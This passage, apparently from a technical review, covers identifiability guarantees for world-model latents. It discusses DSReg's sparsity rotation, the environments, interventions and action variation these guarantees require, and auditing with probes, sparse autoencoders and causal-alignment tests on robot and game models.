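A and B affect different sets of observed variables, with five dependencies in total. But x1 and x2 both equal √2·y1, so each depends on only one of the rotated latents. Only x3 depends on both, which makes four dependencies, so choosing the sparsest representation gives the wrong latents. The rotation can remove a dependence from x1 because A and B affect x1 in the same ratio in every scene. The assumption excludes any such fixed linear relation among the derivatives of an observed variable. If x1 and x2 were A + sin B, the effect of B would vary from scene to scene, and no single rotation could remove a dependence in all of them.

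A modest amount of nonlinearity appears to be enough for DSReg to separate the latents. Zheng and colleagues blended linear and nonlinear observation functions and found that DSReg returned mixed latents when the functions were purely linear, but the MCC passed 0.9 once the nonlinear part had a weight of about 0.1. Camera images are unlikely to be exactly linear in the latents. However, engineers often design sensors to respond linearly, and a linear sensor that responds to two latents at once would violate the assumption.

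The proof compares any mixed solution with a separated one:

1. Without cancellation, a mixed latent affects everything that any of its ingredients affects.
2. Because a rotation is invertible, we can pair each mixed latent with one of its own ingredients so that every ingredient has exactly one partner.
3. Replacing each mixed latent by its partner can only shrink its footprint or leave it unchanged. The separated solution therefore never has more dependencies.
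4. In a tie, each partner's footprint would have to contain the footprints of all the other ingredients in the same mixture. Consider the ingredient with the smallest footprint. Another ingredient's footprint would have to fit inside it, so the two would be identical, which Structural Diversity forbids.

### From the theorem to an algorithm

In practice nobody knows the Jacobian, so DSReg has to estimate it from observations and learned latents:

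1. Train the encoder, whiten its output so that the latents are uncorrelated with variance one, and freeze it.
2. Choose the observed variables, and pick a set of example scenes called anchors.
3. For each anchor, find the scenes with the most similar latents. Fit a linear regression that predicts the observed variables from the latents in this neighbourhood. Its coefficients estimate the local Jacobian.
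4. Find the rotation that minimises the sum of the absolute values of the rotated Jacobians' entries, averaged over the anchors.
5. Apply that rotation to the latents.

Step 3 needs more neighbours than latents, and Zheng and colleagues recommend one and a half times as many. The regressions use the observations only locally, and no step uses labels or learns to reconstruct a whole image.

Step 4 replaces the count in the theorem with a sum because a count gives an optimiser no slope to follow. If all three derivatives in the first example equal 1, the sum is 3 for A and B, 3.05 after a rotation of one degree and 4.24 after 45 degrees, so an optimiser can approach the answer gradually. But the sum also depends on how large the derivatives are, so it can be smallest at a rotation that slightly mixes the variables, even when the count would give the right answer. Zheng and colleagues found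 this in synthetic worlds where DSReg received exact derivatives and still averaged an MCC of 0.90. In other synthetic tests, they closed the remaining gap by refining the result with a count of entries above a small threshold.

They also prove that the thresholded count tolerates errors in the estimated derivatives. In one small world with two latents and typical derivatives around 1, the theorem guarantees that each recovered axis lies within about 16 degrees of a true one if the threshold and the largest error together stay below about 0.10. In their tests, recovery succeeded well beyond this range. The experiments mostly use the sum of absolute values, which has no corresponding theorem.

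### How well it recovers the latents

The most informative tests use encoders trained from pixels. Zheng and colleagues generated two sets of small images from eight independent Gaussian factors and trained convolutional networks on them with LeJEPA. Each factor controls the intensity of one coloured region in the first set and moves one object along its own lane in the second. A third test uses 3DShapes, a benchmark with an independently built renderer and six factors: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's scale, shape and orientation.

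| Images | R² of a linear map from the latents | MCC with LeJEPA alone | MCC after DSReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured regions | 0.918 | 0.625 | 0.958 |
| Objects in lanes | 0.924 | 0.591 | 0.961 |
| 3DShapes | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.921 |

DSReg's rotation leaves the R² unchanged, so the rise in MCC comes entirely from separating variables that the encoder already contained.

For the first two sets, Zheng and colleagues also fitted an oracle, the best possible rotation, using the true latents as labels. Without labels, DSReg came within 0.001 of this oracle, even when the encoder had 16 or 32 outputs for the eight latents. The remaining error therefore comes almost entirely from the encoder. Standard methods that choose a rotation from the latents alone, such as principal component analysis and a common form of linear ICA, left the latents nearly as mixed as before.

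Separated latents are also much easier to name from a few labelled examples. One test used a handful of them to pick a single latent for each factor and fit a straight line to it. With LeJEPA alone, the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. After DSReg, they explained 88 per cent of the variation for coloured regions and 90 per cent for objects in lanes. Forecasting improved less with a model in which each output could use only one input, where the R² of five-step predictions rose from 0.74 to 0.81.

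As the theory predicts, DSReg could not separate two latents with identical footprints in synthetic worlds. It still isolated the pair from everything else, and the two learned latents together contained almost exactly the same information as the two true ones. When the footprints differed in a single observed variable, DSReg recovered both latents, though more anchors improved the results.

Separate tests of the rotation step used far more latents. With 2,048 randomly mixed latents, DSReg reached an MCC of 0.82, while the mixture itself would score about 0.09. These tests started from an exact rotation of the true latents, so they show that the search scales but not that an encoder can learn so many variables.

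### A guarantee added to a frozen encoder

The most important result for comparing built-in variables with ones found afterwards is that waiting until training was over caused no measurable loss in MCC. On 3DShapes, DSReg reached an MCC of 0.921 when Zheng and colleagues applied it to a finished, frozen encoder. Learning the rotation during training gave 0.906, and a final fit afterwards raised this to 0.922. However, the rotation never influenced the encoder in either case, so we can't tell from this experiment whether training the encoder itself for sparse dependencies would work better.

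Engineers can also keep an existing predictor by undoing the rotation before each prediction and reapplying it afterwards. DSReg is applied after training, like a post-hoc audit, but has the kind of proof that supports training-time design. A sparse autoencoder looks for features that are active in few scenes, whereas DSReg looks for latents that each affect few observed variables, even if they vary in every scene.

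The guarantee depends on how well training has already identified the latents. DSReg applies the same rotation to every scene, so it can't correct the twisted encoder, whose angle of rotation changes with the objects' positions. Linear identifiability is enough, because whitening reduces any invertible linear mixture of independent Gaussian latents to a rotation. If an off-the-shelf video model lacks this property, DSReg will still return the sparsest latents it can find, but with no guarantee that they correspond to variables in the world.

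In a test on dSprites, a set of pictures of simple shapes, the premise held only in part. A linear map from the latents to the true factors had an R² of about 0.53, and DSReg reached an average MCC of 0.60 in one set of ten runs. No single latent can predict a factor better than all the latents together, so this R² limits the MCC to about 0.73. Zheng and colleagues attribute the weak result to the encoder. The limit partly supports them, but 0.60 is below it, so the rotation may also have some error.

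### What the choice of observed variables assumes

Zheng and colleagues have tested DSReg only on simulated or rendered benchmarks, not on a physical robot. DSReg improved control in all three simulated environments they tried, including one where a robot arm slides a puck. But these control tests used the simulator's true state, multiplied by a random rotation, in place of learned latents. They show that separated variables help a controller, but they don't show whether a world model trained on such tasks would satisfy the premise.

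Structural Diversity is harder to satisfy in real images because a footprint covers all scenes at once. If the cup and the knife can each be anywhere on the table, over many images both affect every pixel that shows the table. Their footprints are then identical and Structural Diversity fails, even though the two objects occupy different places in any one image. The benchmark with moving objects avoids this by keeping each object in its own lane. The pixel condition of Brady and colleagues applies to one scene at a time, so it allows objects to move.

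DSReg's practical objective may work better than its theorem suggests. It adds up absolute values separately for each anchor scene, and in a scene where the cup and knife are apart, mixing their variables raises the sum. It could therefore separate objects that move freely, but experiments with objects confined to lanes can't test this. The shapes in dSprites vary in both horizontal and vertical position, but each picture contains only one shape, and the encoder was too inaccurate to give a clear answer.

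The two coordinates of a single object are even harder to separate. For a round cup seen from above, left–right and forward–back movements change the same kinds of pixels, and no pair of perpendicular directions stands out. DSReg could at best isolate a two-dimensional block for the cup's position. That is enough for a specification that only limits how far an object moves, but an instruction to move the cup left needs a particular direction, which someone would have to supply with a few labels.

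The choice of observed variables in step 2 is an assumption. In their image tests, Zheng and colleagues fixed a set of averages over pixels before fitting. They warn that dense random projections of the observations would destroy the footprints, because each projected value would combine pixels from all over the image. Such projections can keep all the information in the image and still make every latent appear to affect every projected value. DSReg relies on the axes of the measurements to find the axes of the latents, so its users need a reason to think the individual measurements are meaningful units.

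Some observed variables are natural units. A pixel records light from one small region, and a sensor on a robot's joint measures mainly that joint. Questions on educational tests are an even clearer case, because somebody wrote each one to test something in particular. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) models each student as having or lacking certain skills, with each question depending on only a few of them. It proves that, under mild conditions and for almost all parameter values, the responses alone determine which skills each question depends on, up to the naming of the skills.

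Engineers can also assign meanings to variables directly. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025) recommends dividing a model's latents by physical role and training them with whatever labels are available, from exact positions to rough ranges. The variables then have names from the start, but no identifiability theorem shows that each latent contains only what its name implies. DSReg has such a theorem and needs no labels, provided that the measurements keep the variables' effects distinct. Using features from a pretrained vision network as the measurements would need separate justification, since the network may already have spread every object across all of them.

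## The data that the guarantees require

DSReg separates variables by the layout of the measurements, so it needs no special data beyond what trained the encoder. Most identifiability proofs depend instead on how the observations were collected. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) shows that 31 such results follow from one idea. The learner receives several batches of data and usually requires information about which batches share some property of the latents, such as an exact value or a distribution. A representation that preserves this property isolates the latents that have it, provided that mixing in any other latent would break the property. The results differ mainly in what the batches share and how many batches they require.

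### Environments, interventions, pairs and time

An *environment* is a batch of data in which the latents follow their own distribution. Suppose that a robot works in several kitchens. Each kitchen has its own usual position and spread for the cup and for the knife, and the same camera records them all. The name of the kitchen is then an auxiliary label of the kind that *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* uses. If the latents are independent and Gaussian, the logarithm of their density in kitchen e differs from its value in a reference kitchen by

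Σ (a_ei z_i + b_ei z_i²) + constant.

Each latent contributes two coefficients, one for a shift in its average and one for a change in its spread. The proof treats these differences as linear equations, so n latents require 2n linearly independent rows of coefficients. A kitchen with the same habits as an earlier one doesn't add an independent row. With the reference kitchen, n latents need 2n + 1 environments, the number that Rajendran and colleagues derive when they adapt the proof to their own setting. The cup and the knife therefore need five kitchens, and a hundred latents need 201.

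Identifying latents that cause one another requires more environments. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows each environment to change several causal relationships at once, even if nobody knows which ones changed. It assumes that each latent is a function of its direct causes plus Gaussian noise. The proof uses derivatives of the log density up to the third order, and the environments must vary enough to make the relevant derivatives linearly independent. If people look at the cup to decide where to put the knife, there are seven such derivatives, so the theorem requires eight environments instead of five. Ten latents in a causal chain require more than twice as many environments as ten independent ones.

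This theorem also leaves more ambiguity, because a learned latent may still be mixed with some of its causes. For example, the knife's latent could record the distance from the knife to the cup instead of the knife's position on the table. A monitor that limits changes in this latent would raise an alarm even if only the cup had moved.

Interventions can reduce the number of batches. If each experiment sets only one latent, the number of experiments must grow in proportion to the number of latents. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) proves that setting several latents at once can reduce the number of experiments to roughly the logarithm of the number of latents, even if nobody knows which latents each experiment set. For any two latents, one experiment must set the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Four experiments are enough for six latents if each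 latent is set in a different pair of experiments, and 13 are enough for 1,000 latents if each is set in a different group of six.

The theorem of Lee and colleagues also requires data without interventions, including a version in which the noise in each latent is scaled by a different factor. It covers only observations that are linear in the latents, so it does not apply to camera images. For nonlinear observations, Yao and colleagues derive a result that uses one imperfect intervention per latent, which changes how the latent responds to its causes without making it independent of them.

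Before-and-after pairs rely on exact values instead of distributions. A robot photographs the table, moves the cup and takes another photograph. The knife's position is the same in both photographs, but any function that depends on the cup's position will differ in at least some pairs. An encoder whose output never changes across such pairs can therefore depend only on the latents that stayed the same, which isolates them as a block. Isolating n latents individually takes n kinds of pair, each leaving a different latent unchanged, and the engineers have to know which kind each pair is.

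Guarantees based on temporal dependence require only one collection of frame pairs, however many latents there are. But the LeJEPA theorem assumes that the latents are independent, Gaussian and all change at the same speed, and it recovers them only up to a rotation.

| Data | Batches needed for n latents | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Environments, independent latents | 2n + 1 | A company with robots at many different sites |
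| Environments, causally linked latents | More, rising with the number of links | The same company, with many more sites |
| Interventions on one latent at a time | In proportion to n | A laboratory that can set each variable, or the owner of a simulator |
| Interventions on several latents, linear observations | About log n, plus data without interventions | A genetics laboratory that edits several genes at once |
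| Before-and-after pairs | n kinds, if each leaves one latent unchanged | A robot that can move some objects and keep the others still |
| Temporal dependence | 1 | Anyone with a video camera |

Even deliberate experiments may not produce data that satisfy the assumptions of any of these theorems. Yao and colleagues describe an ecology data set whose collectors had several views of each scene and could carry out some interventions. Neither multi-view nor interventional methods applied directly, because the data did not meet their assumptions.

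### What a model can learn about actions

A planner needs to know what each available action would do, which a theorem about the state alone does not cover. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend the LeJEPA guarantee to models that receive actions. They assume that the true latents follow

z′ = Az + Ba + ξ,

where a is the action, A describes how the state changes by itself, B describes the effect of the action, and ξ is Gaussian noise. The *behaviour policy* is the rule that chose the actions in the training data. The theorem assumes that states and actions are jointly Gaussian under this policy and that the latents keep a standard Gaussian distribution over time. Engineers train an encoder together with a predictor that receives both the learned latents and the action. The best possible pair recovers z up to a rotation, and the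 correct A and B in the rotated coordinates, if two margins are both positive.

The *representation margin* depends on R, the covariance matrix of Az + Ba. This is the part of the next state that the current state and action predict, and each eigenvalue of R is the predictable fraction of the variance in one direction. The margin is

λmin(R) − λmax(R)².

By the same Hermite argument as for LeJEPA, at most a fraction λmax(R)² of the variance of any purely nonlinear feature is predictable. A positive margin therefore means that even the least predictable direction of the true state is more predictable than any such feature. If the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.7, the margin is 0.7 − 0.8² = 0.06, so the condition holds. If they are 0.9 and 0.5, the margin is 0.5 − 0.9² = −0.31, so the condition fails.

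This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues fixed one eigenvalue at 0.6 and raised the other from 0.1 to 0.6. The margin became positive when the second eigenvalue passed 0.36, but the error fell smoothly through that point. A small positive margin also gives only a weak guarantee when training is imperfect. The bound on the encoder's error is proportional to its excess loss divided by the margin, so a margin of 0.06 multiplies the excess loss by about 17.

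The behaviour policy can change this margin because R includes the effects of actions. Suppose 60 per cent of the variance in the cup's next position is predictable. The knife's next position is half its current one plus noise, so 25 per cent of its variance is predictable, and the margin is 0.25 − 0.6² = −0.11. If the robot also gives the knife random pushes with half the variance of the noise, and the model receives each push as an input, the predictable share of the knife's variance rises to 50 per cent and the margin rises to 0.14.

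The *action-variation margin* measures how much the actions vary once the state is known. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the average covariance of a given z, and it is zero if the state fixes the action in any direction. Suppose that the cup really follows z′ = 0.9z + 0.4a plus noise, and that the robot always pushes it back towards the centre with a = −0.5z. The log then shows z′ = 0.7z plus noise, and three models fit it equally well:

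- z′ = 0.9z + 0.4a, which is correct;
- z′ = 0.7z, in which pushing has no effect;
- z′ = 0.5z − 0.4a, in which a push to the left moves the cup to the right.

More data from this policy cannot distinguish between them. In general, when a = Kz, the data determine only the sum A + BK.

A little random variation in the actions removes the ambiguity in principle, but errors can remain large. Zhang and colleagues consider policies that add independent noise of standard deviation σ to each action, which makes the action-variation margin σ². They compare a model's error on the policy's own actions with its error when the actions vary freely, with variance one around the same average. For any σ above zero, they construct a model whose error on the freely varying actions is 1/σ² times its error on the policy's own, or 100 times when σ = 0.1. A model with low training error can therefore perform this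 much worse when actions vary freely, though training will not necessarily produce such a model.

They also varied σ from 0 to 1 in simulations with two latents and two action dimensions. At σ = 0, the trained models predicted the effects of the policy's own actions accurately but made large errors on other actions, even though they had recovered the state well. A planner that used these models to choose among 210 action sequences often ended far from its goal. As σ increased, the planner's average error fell almost to zero. The overall distribution of actions was the same for every σ, so a histogram of the logged actions would not have revealed the problem.

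These were small linear worlds, but varied actions are needed more generally. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives two conditions for learning the effects of actions from a log, without assuming linear dynamics. Every action the planner considers must have had some chance of occurring in the same circumstances. The log must also record anything that influenced both the choice of action and its outcome. Suppose a human demonstrator moves full cups slowly, and full cups spill more often. If the log does not show how full each cup was, a model trained on it may learn that slow movements cause spills.

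### A robot arm moved by a trained policy

Klindt and colleagues used Reacher, a simulated arm with a shoulder and a wrist, to test how the choice of training data affects the recovery of the state. The arm's two joint angles are the true latents. The researchers trained encoders with LeJEPA on 100,000 pairs of rendered images, without giving the encoders the actions. In one version, they drew the angles from a Gaussian distribution and changed them exactly as the theorem assumes. In the other, the angles came from 10,000 episodes in which a policy trained by reinforcement learning controlled the arm.

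With Gaussian samples, R² rose from 0.67 when the correlation between the two images' angles was 0.3 to 0.95 when it was 0.9 or higher. With the policy's trajectories, the results depended on how many frames separated the two images:

| Frames apart | Correlation over time: shoulder, wrist | R², learned latents from angles | R², shoulder from latents | R², wrist from latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
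| 1 | 1.000, 0.999 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.997, 0.991 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.992, 0.982 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.981, 0.963 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.915, 0.863 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Klindt and colleagues emphasise that R² never exceeded 0.5 on trajectories. They are referring to the third column, where the score falls when the learned latents contain nonlinear functions of the angles. An auditor who wants to read the angles from the latents would look at the last two columns, where the scores reach 0.80 and 0.78 at eight frames. So with the policy's data, the angles could be read fairly well from the latents, but the latents' geometry was distorted.

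The distortion made planning worse. Klindt and colleagues drew straight lines in the latent space between 30 pairs of start and goal images, then found the stored image closest to each point along the lines. With the Gaussian encoder, the arm's path was about as short as a straight line in joint angles. The trajectory encoder produced longer, curved paths. Such a detour could matter if a knife lay beside the direct route.

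The experiment cannot show which feature of the policy's data caused the poor result, because several assumptions failed together. The wrist spent much of its time near two positions, and the joints changed at different speeds. In 13.6 per cent of samples, the shoulder was more than half a turn from zero, where different recorded angles can produce the same image. The wrist's correlation at separations of two and four frames was lower than the square of the shoulder's, so the encoder may have replaced the wrist's angle with a nonlinear function of the shoulder's.

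The scoring also put the trajectory encoders at a disadvantage. Klindt and colleagues tested every encoder on images with Gaussian joint angles, many of which the policy seldom produced. This test is reasonable for a planner that may try new movements, but it doesn't show how well the encoders would monitor the same policy while it runs.

### Task logs and exploratory data

Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk with equal variation in every direction. Robots that do useful work produce very different data. A skilled policy visits a small range of states and takes nearly the same action each time it returns to one. It also avoids accidents, so a competent household robot rarely pushes a cup into a knife, and its logs contain little evidence about the event that is most important for the model to predict under a safety specification. Random pushes would supply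 that evidence, but they are dangerous near a real knife. A simulator can provide them safely, if somebody can show that it matches the real kitchen closely enough.

In practice, a neural network may ignore the action input. *AnyGoal* (2026) explains that when the behaviour policy rarely varies its actions, a model can achieve low error by predicting what the policy usually does next. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) found this failure in Four Rooms, a small simulated maze. A model trained on 150 expert trajectories predicted the expert's usual next move almost regardless of the action it received. With 300,000 trajectories from the same source, the same model responded almost perfectly to actions.

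This result makes task logs look more useful, since rare deviations from the usual action can add up to good coverage. It is consistent with the theory if the expert sometimes took different actions in the same place, because the log then contains a little of the missing evidence. The paper suggests that today's largest video-trained world models may respond only moderately to actions because they, too, have seen too little data. But a small maze has few combinations of state and action. In a kitchen, a log may never include some of the dangerous ones, and collecting more of the same data would then help very slowly or not at all.

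### Identifying only some of the variables

Engineers who need only a few variables can identify them with fewer data sets. Rajendran and colleagues define a concept as a direction in the latent space, such as one along which an object becomes redder. They start with an unfiltered collection of images and add filtered collections that favour particular values of one or more concepts. If these are varied enough, n + 2 data sets in all are enough to identify n concepts, however many other latents there are. For example, identifying five concepts takes seven data sets even if the world has 1,000 latents, whereas recovering all the latents would take about 1,000 data sets.

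For each ordered pair of concepts, at least one collection must be filtered on the first but not the second. The theorem also assumes that the filter selects images using a measurement of the concept with Gaussian noise. In synthetic tests with two to four concepts and three to eight latents, R² was between 0.94 and 0.99. This approach suits someone who has a large image archive but cannot run experiments. However, a person or another model must recognise which images show the cup near the edge of the table, so the method replaces interventions with a form of labelling.

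A task can also determine which variables to recover. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the latents relevant to a task are identifiable as a group if training limits the number of latents on which each task depends. Without that limit, the theorem guarantees only that a general-purpose model uses at least the true number of latents for the task, so irrelevant ones may be mixed in. The proof doesn't require interventions or dependence over time, but it assumes unlimited data, and the tasks must be known or inferred separately.

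Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to demonstrations in *CAUSALWAM*. They study world action models, which predict how a scene will change and also generate a robot's actions. In a block-stacking task, the positions of the blocks influence the demonstrator's actions but the tablecloth does not. Cheng and colleagues prove that observations and actions alone identify the latents that influence the actions, as a group separate from the other latents. The proof requires that the fitted model have no more dependencies of actions on latents than the true process has, and that accidental cancellations not hide any true dependency. The two groups of latents may be correlated.

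In a simulated test, four of 20 latents influenced the action. The four that the model selected predicted the true ones with an R² of 0.996 and contained almost no extra information about the rest. Cheng and colleagues also added a sparse path from the image to the actions in Cosmos 3, a large world model from Nvidia. Average success on a set of simulated kitchen tasks nearly doubled. On the four tasks where the robot did best, it succeeded 71 per cent of the time. This fell to 60 per cent when the action generator received only the parts of the image that the sparse path had selected, and to 25 per cent when it received the same number of parts chosen at random. The theorem does not directly cover this larger system, because the system normally keeps its original, unrestricted path as well.

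Demonstrations can support this result even when they don't show what untried actions would do, because Cheng and colleagues identify what the demonstrator responded to. A planner needs to know what would happen if the robot did something else. Cheng and colleagues' theorem also requires each action's sensitivity to its causes to vary between states. This condition fails if an action is a fixed linear combination of two latents, as in the policies that Zhang and colleagues analysed, because the ratio of the two sensitivities never changes.

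The identified block may also leave out something important for safety. If the knife was always out of reach during the demonstrations, it never influenced an action, so the model may treat it as irrelevant. If both the cup and the knife influenced the actions, they belong to the same block, and the model may still mix them. Cheng and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it does not separate individual latents within the block.

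### What an audit needs instead

An auditor needs labelled examples and access to the model, but does not have to control how the robot collected its data. Klindt and colleagues fitted a linear regression to 10,000 labelled images to read the two Reacher angles from the latents. The simulator supplied those labels, so nobody had to annotate the images. They tested encoders of natural photographs on 43,603 images that people had annotated for 17 factors. After they balanced the examples with and without each factor, only nine factors had more than 1,000 examples. It would be similarly hard to label enough examples of a rare hazard. Training data that make the encoder linearly identifiable can reduce the labelling required, because such an encoder needs only a few labelled scenes.

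The auditor must also be able to record the model's latents for chosen inputs. The auditor has to change a latent and rerun the predictor to find out how the model uses that latent. The developer can do both, but an outside auditor who receives only predicted video can do neither.

An auditor cannot tell from state labels whether the model has learned the effects of actions. The auditor has to try actions that the behaviour policy would not have chosen and compare the results with the model's predictions. Estimating the error may take far fewer trials than training would, but they have to be the same kind of trials, including any too dangerous to run on a real robot.

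## How a trained world model's variables are audited

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues audited a network they had trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They used small probes to recover the positions of the discs from the network's activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match that board. Researchers now use both tests, reading activations and editing them, on models of video games, robots and filmed scenes.

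### From a concept to a tested probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the household robot's model represents the knife's distance from the edge of the table. The audit has five steps:

1. Define the concept as something measurable, here a distance in centimetres.
2. Record the model's latents for many scenes in which somebody has measured that distance.
3. Fit a probe to some of the scenes and calculate its R² on the others.
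4. Test the probe again in conditions that the first scenes did not cover.
5. Change the latents so that the probe reads a different distance, run the predictor, and check that the forecast knife moves accordingly and that nothing else does.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) audited two models that simulate Atari games, IRIS and DIAMOND. The probes used 10,000 frames per game, with labels taken from the game's memory, which stores the positions of the ball and the paddle. In Breakout, a linear probe of IRIS predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 and its vertical position with an R² of 0.58. Using a small neural network as the probe raised these scores only to 0.91 and 0.59, so the linear probe had already found most of what the network found.

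Such scores need controls. Zhang fitted the same probes to raw pixels, to an untrained model and to shuffled labels. None of these probes could locate the ball, but the one fitted to raw pixels recovered the paddle's position with an R² of 0.999. The equally high score from IRIS's latents therefore shows only that the model kept this information, not that it learned to extract it.

The result also depends on the kind of probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, on a benchmark of physically possible and impossible events. The model scored 41 per cent with a linear probe, 57 with a small neural network and 78 with a probe that compares moments in time. A simple probe can miss information that is present in the model, while a flexible one may compute the answer itself.

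Auditors must also decide which layer to examine. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 on a similar task. Accuracy jumped from near chance to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output, so an auditor who examined only the last layer would have underestimated the model.

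For step 4, the auditor should hold out whole episodes so that neighbouring frames, which are almost identical, don't end up in both the training and test sets. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) did this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, and also mapped errors across the states of CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. Velocity errors were largest when the cart or pole moved fast. A good average score could likewise hide large velocity errors when a knife slides quickly.

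Step 5 is harder than it looks, because the direction used to read a variable is not always the direction that changes it. In the linear mixture from the earlier table, the latents are 2z1 + z2 and z1 − 3z2, where z1 is the cup's position and z2 is the knife's. A perfect probe for z1 gives the two latents weights of 3/7 and 1/7. If the auditor shifts the latents in the same 3:1 proportion, the knife also moves, a tenth as far as the cup. Shifting them in the proportion 2:1 moves only the cup.

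Zhang shifted IRIS's hidden states along the probes' weights and found that larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because almost any large enough disturbance would change the predictions. Zhang did not check whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place, and reports no comparison with random directions.

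Joseph and colleagues edited a model's representation of a rolling ball's direction of motion, aiming for a target direction. Editing along one probe direction left the decoded motion more than 80 degrees from the target, hardly better than the 90 degrees expected from random guessing. Editing along all the probe directions together brought it within half a degree. They estimate that direction of motion takes up 40 to 50 features at that depth in the model, so an auditor who expects one latent per concept would fail to control it. But they judged success by the direction a probe decoded after the edit, which doesn't establish that the model's forecasts would change to match.

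### Sparse autoencoders and causal-alignment tests

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Its input is a large collection of recorded latent vectors, and it learns to rebuild each one from a few entries in a dictionary that usually has more entries than the vector has numbers. A common version computes

a = ReLU(TopK(W ẑ)) and ẑ ≈ V a,

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, ReLU removes any negative ones, and each column of V is the direction of one feature. The output is a short list of active features for every moment. The auditor then looks at the scenes that activate a feature most strongly, proposes a name such as "knife near the edge", and tests it like any other concept. Another training run may produce different features.

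In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to robot policies, including world action models. For each feature, they calculated seven statistics, such as the share of episodes in which it was active and how well it predicted the robot's next actions. They checked a sample of features by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest into memorised, reactive and predictive features. Models that first predict the future and then choose actions had the clearest predictive features. This sorting shows when a feature is active and what it correlates with, but someone still has to work out what it represents.

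Sparsity suits events better than positions. The knife always has a position, so a sparse dictionary may divide the table into regions and give each region its own feature. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026), which works with a learned fluid simulator, notes that earlier research concentrated on language and vision, and that physical simulators require features for continuously changing quantities.

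A causal-alignment test checks a specific claim about the model, for example that a certain direction in the latent space encodes the cup's position. For each of many pairs of scenes, the auditor copies the supposed cup component from the second scene's latents into the first scene's and runs the predictor. If the claim is right, the forecast will start with the cup where it was in the second scene and the knife where it was in the first. Researchers call this copying step an interchange intervention. Distributed Alignment Search learns which directions to copy by training a rotation of the latents until the forecasts match the claim as often as possible. The output is a set of directions and the share of new pairs for which the forecast matches the claim.

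The 45-degree mixture of cup and knife shows why the search is necessary. If the cup and knife are at 0 and 1 in the first scene and at 2 and −1 in the second, the learned latents are (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 2.12). Copying only the first latent from the second scene into the first changes nothing, and copying only the second latent moves both objects. Copying the component along the diagonal between the two latents moves the cup to 2 and leaves the knife at 1.

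Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, set a stricter test. Their model uses a hidden state of 192 numbers to simulate two colliding discs. They edited the state once, to change one component of a disc's velocity, and let the model run for 12 steps without correction. The resulting path had to match the true simulator's and differ from the paths produced by no edit, random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. Edits confined to four dimensions passed, and, as required, the result held in at least two of three newly trained copies. Edits to a disc's position failed the controls.

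The velocity result is strong evidence that the four dimensions play a causal role. However, the training data included examples of such velocity changes, which may have made the model easier to edit. The four dimensions are also not a self-contained velocity variable, because the effect of an edit quickly spread through the rest of the hidden state.

### Concepts that a probe can read but forecasts don't use

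A concept is *decodable* if a probe can recover it from the latents. The model *uses* the concept if its forecasts depend on it the way real outcomes do. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider separated the two by taking CartPole's true state as the latents and adding noise only to the predicted transitions. Probes kept an R² of 1, while a planner that relied on the predictions did worse as the noise increased.

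In *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (July 2026), Tan, Xu and colleagues reported an audit that measures both properties. In their simulated environment, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, stiffness and drag (how quickly they slow down). They trained world models on 4,000 episodes, fitted linear probes on another 1,600 and tested them on a further 800. They then compared, as a ratio, how strongly the models' forecasts and the simulator's true outcomes depended on each hidden quantity. A ratio of 1 means the forecasts depend on the quantity as strongly as the true outcomes do, and 0 means they don't depend on it.

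One experiment compared a standard model with another that had extra training targets, each a simple function of one hidden quantity. A third model received the true quantities as inputs.

| Hidden quantity | R² of probe: standard, extra targets | Forecast ratio: standard, extra targets | Forecast ratio with true quantities as inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.10, 0.48 | 0.05, 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Stiffness | 0.67, 0.83 | 0.62, 0.72 | 0.89 |
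| Drag | 0.06, 0.41 | 0.07, 0.12 | 0.55 |

The extra targets made mass much easier to read from the latents, but they did not reduce the error in the forecast effect of a push, which still depended on mass only about a quarter as strongly as it should have. Tan and colleagues then froze the latents and retrained only the part of the model that makes the forecast to predict the difference a push makes. The error was 0.19, compared with 0.34 when they trained the same part to predict future latents. The latents therefore already contained much of the necessary information, but the model wasn't using it in its forecasts.

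Drag gave the most worrying result. When objects were gliding freely, a probe could read drag almost perfectly from the model with extra targets, yet the model forecast longer glides for objects with more drag. A monitor attached to this model would show the right drag while a planner acted on forecasts that changed in the wrong direction. In another model, drag was harder to read, but the forecast glides shortened with drag at almost exactly the correct rate (a ratio of 1.04). A failed linear probe is poor evidence that a model lacks a concept. These models had only about five million parameters, and larger ones may do better on both tests.

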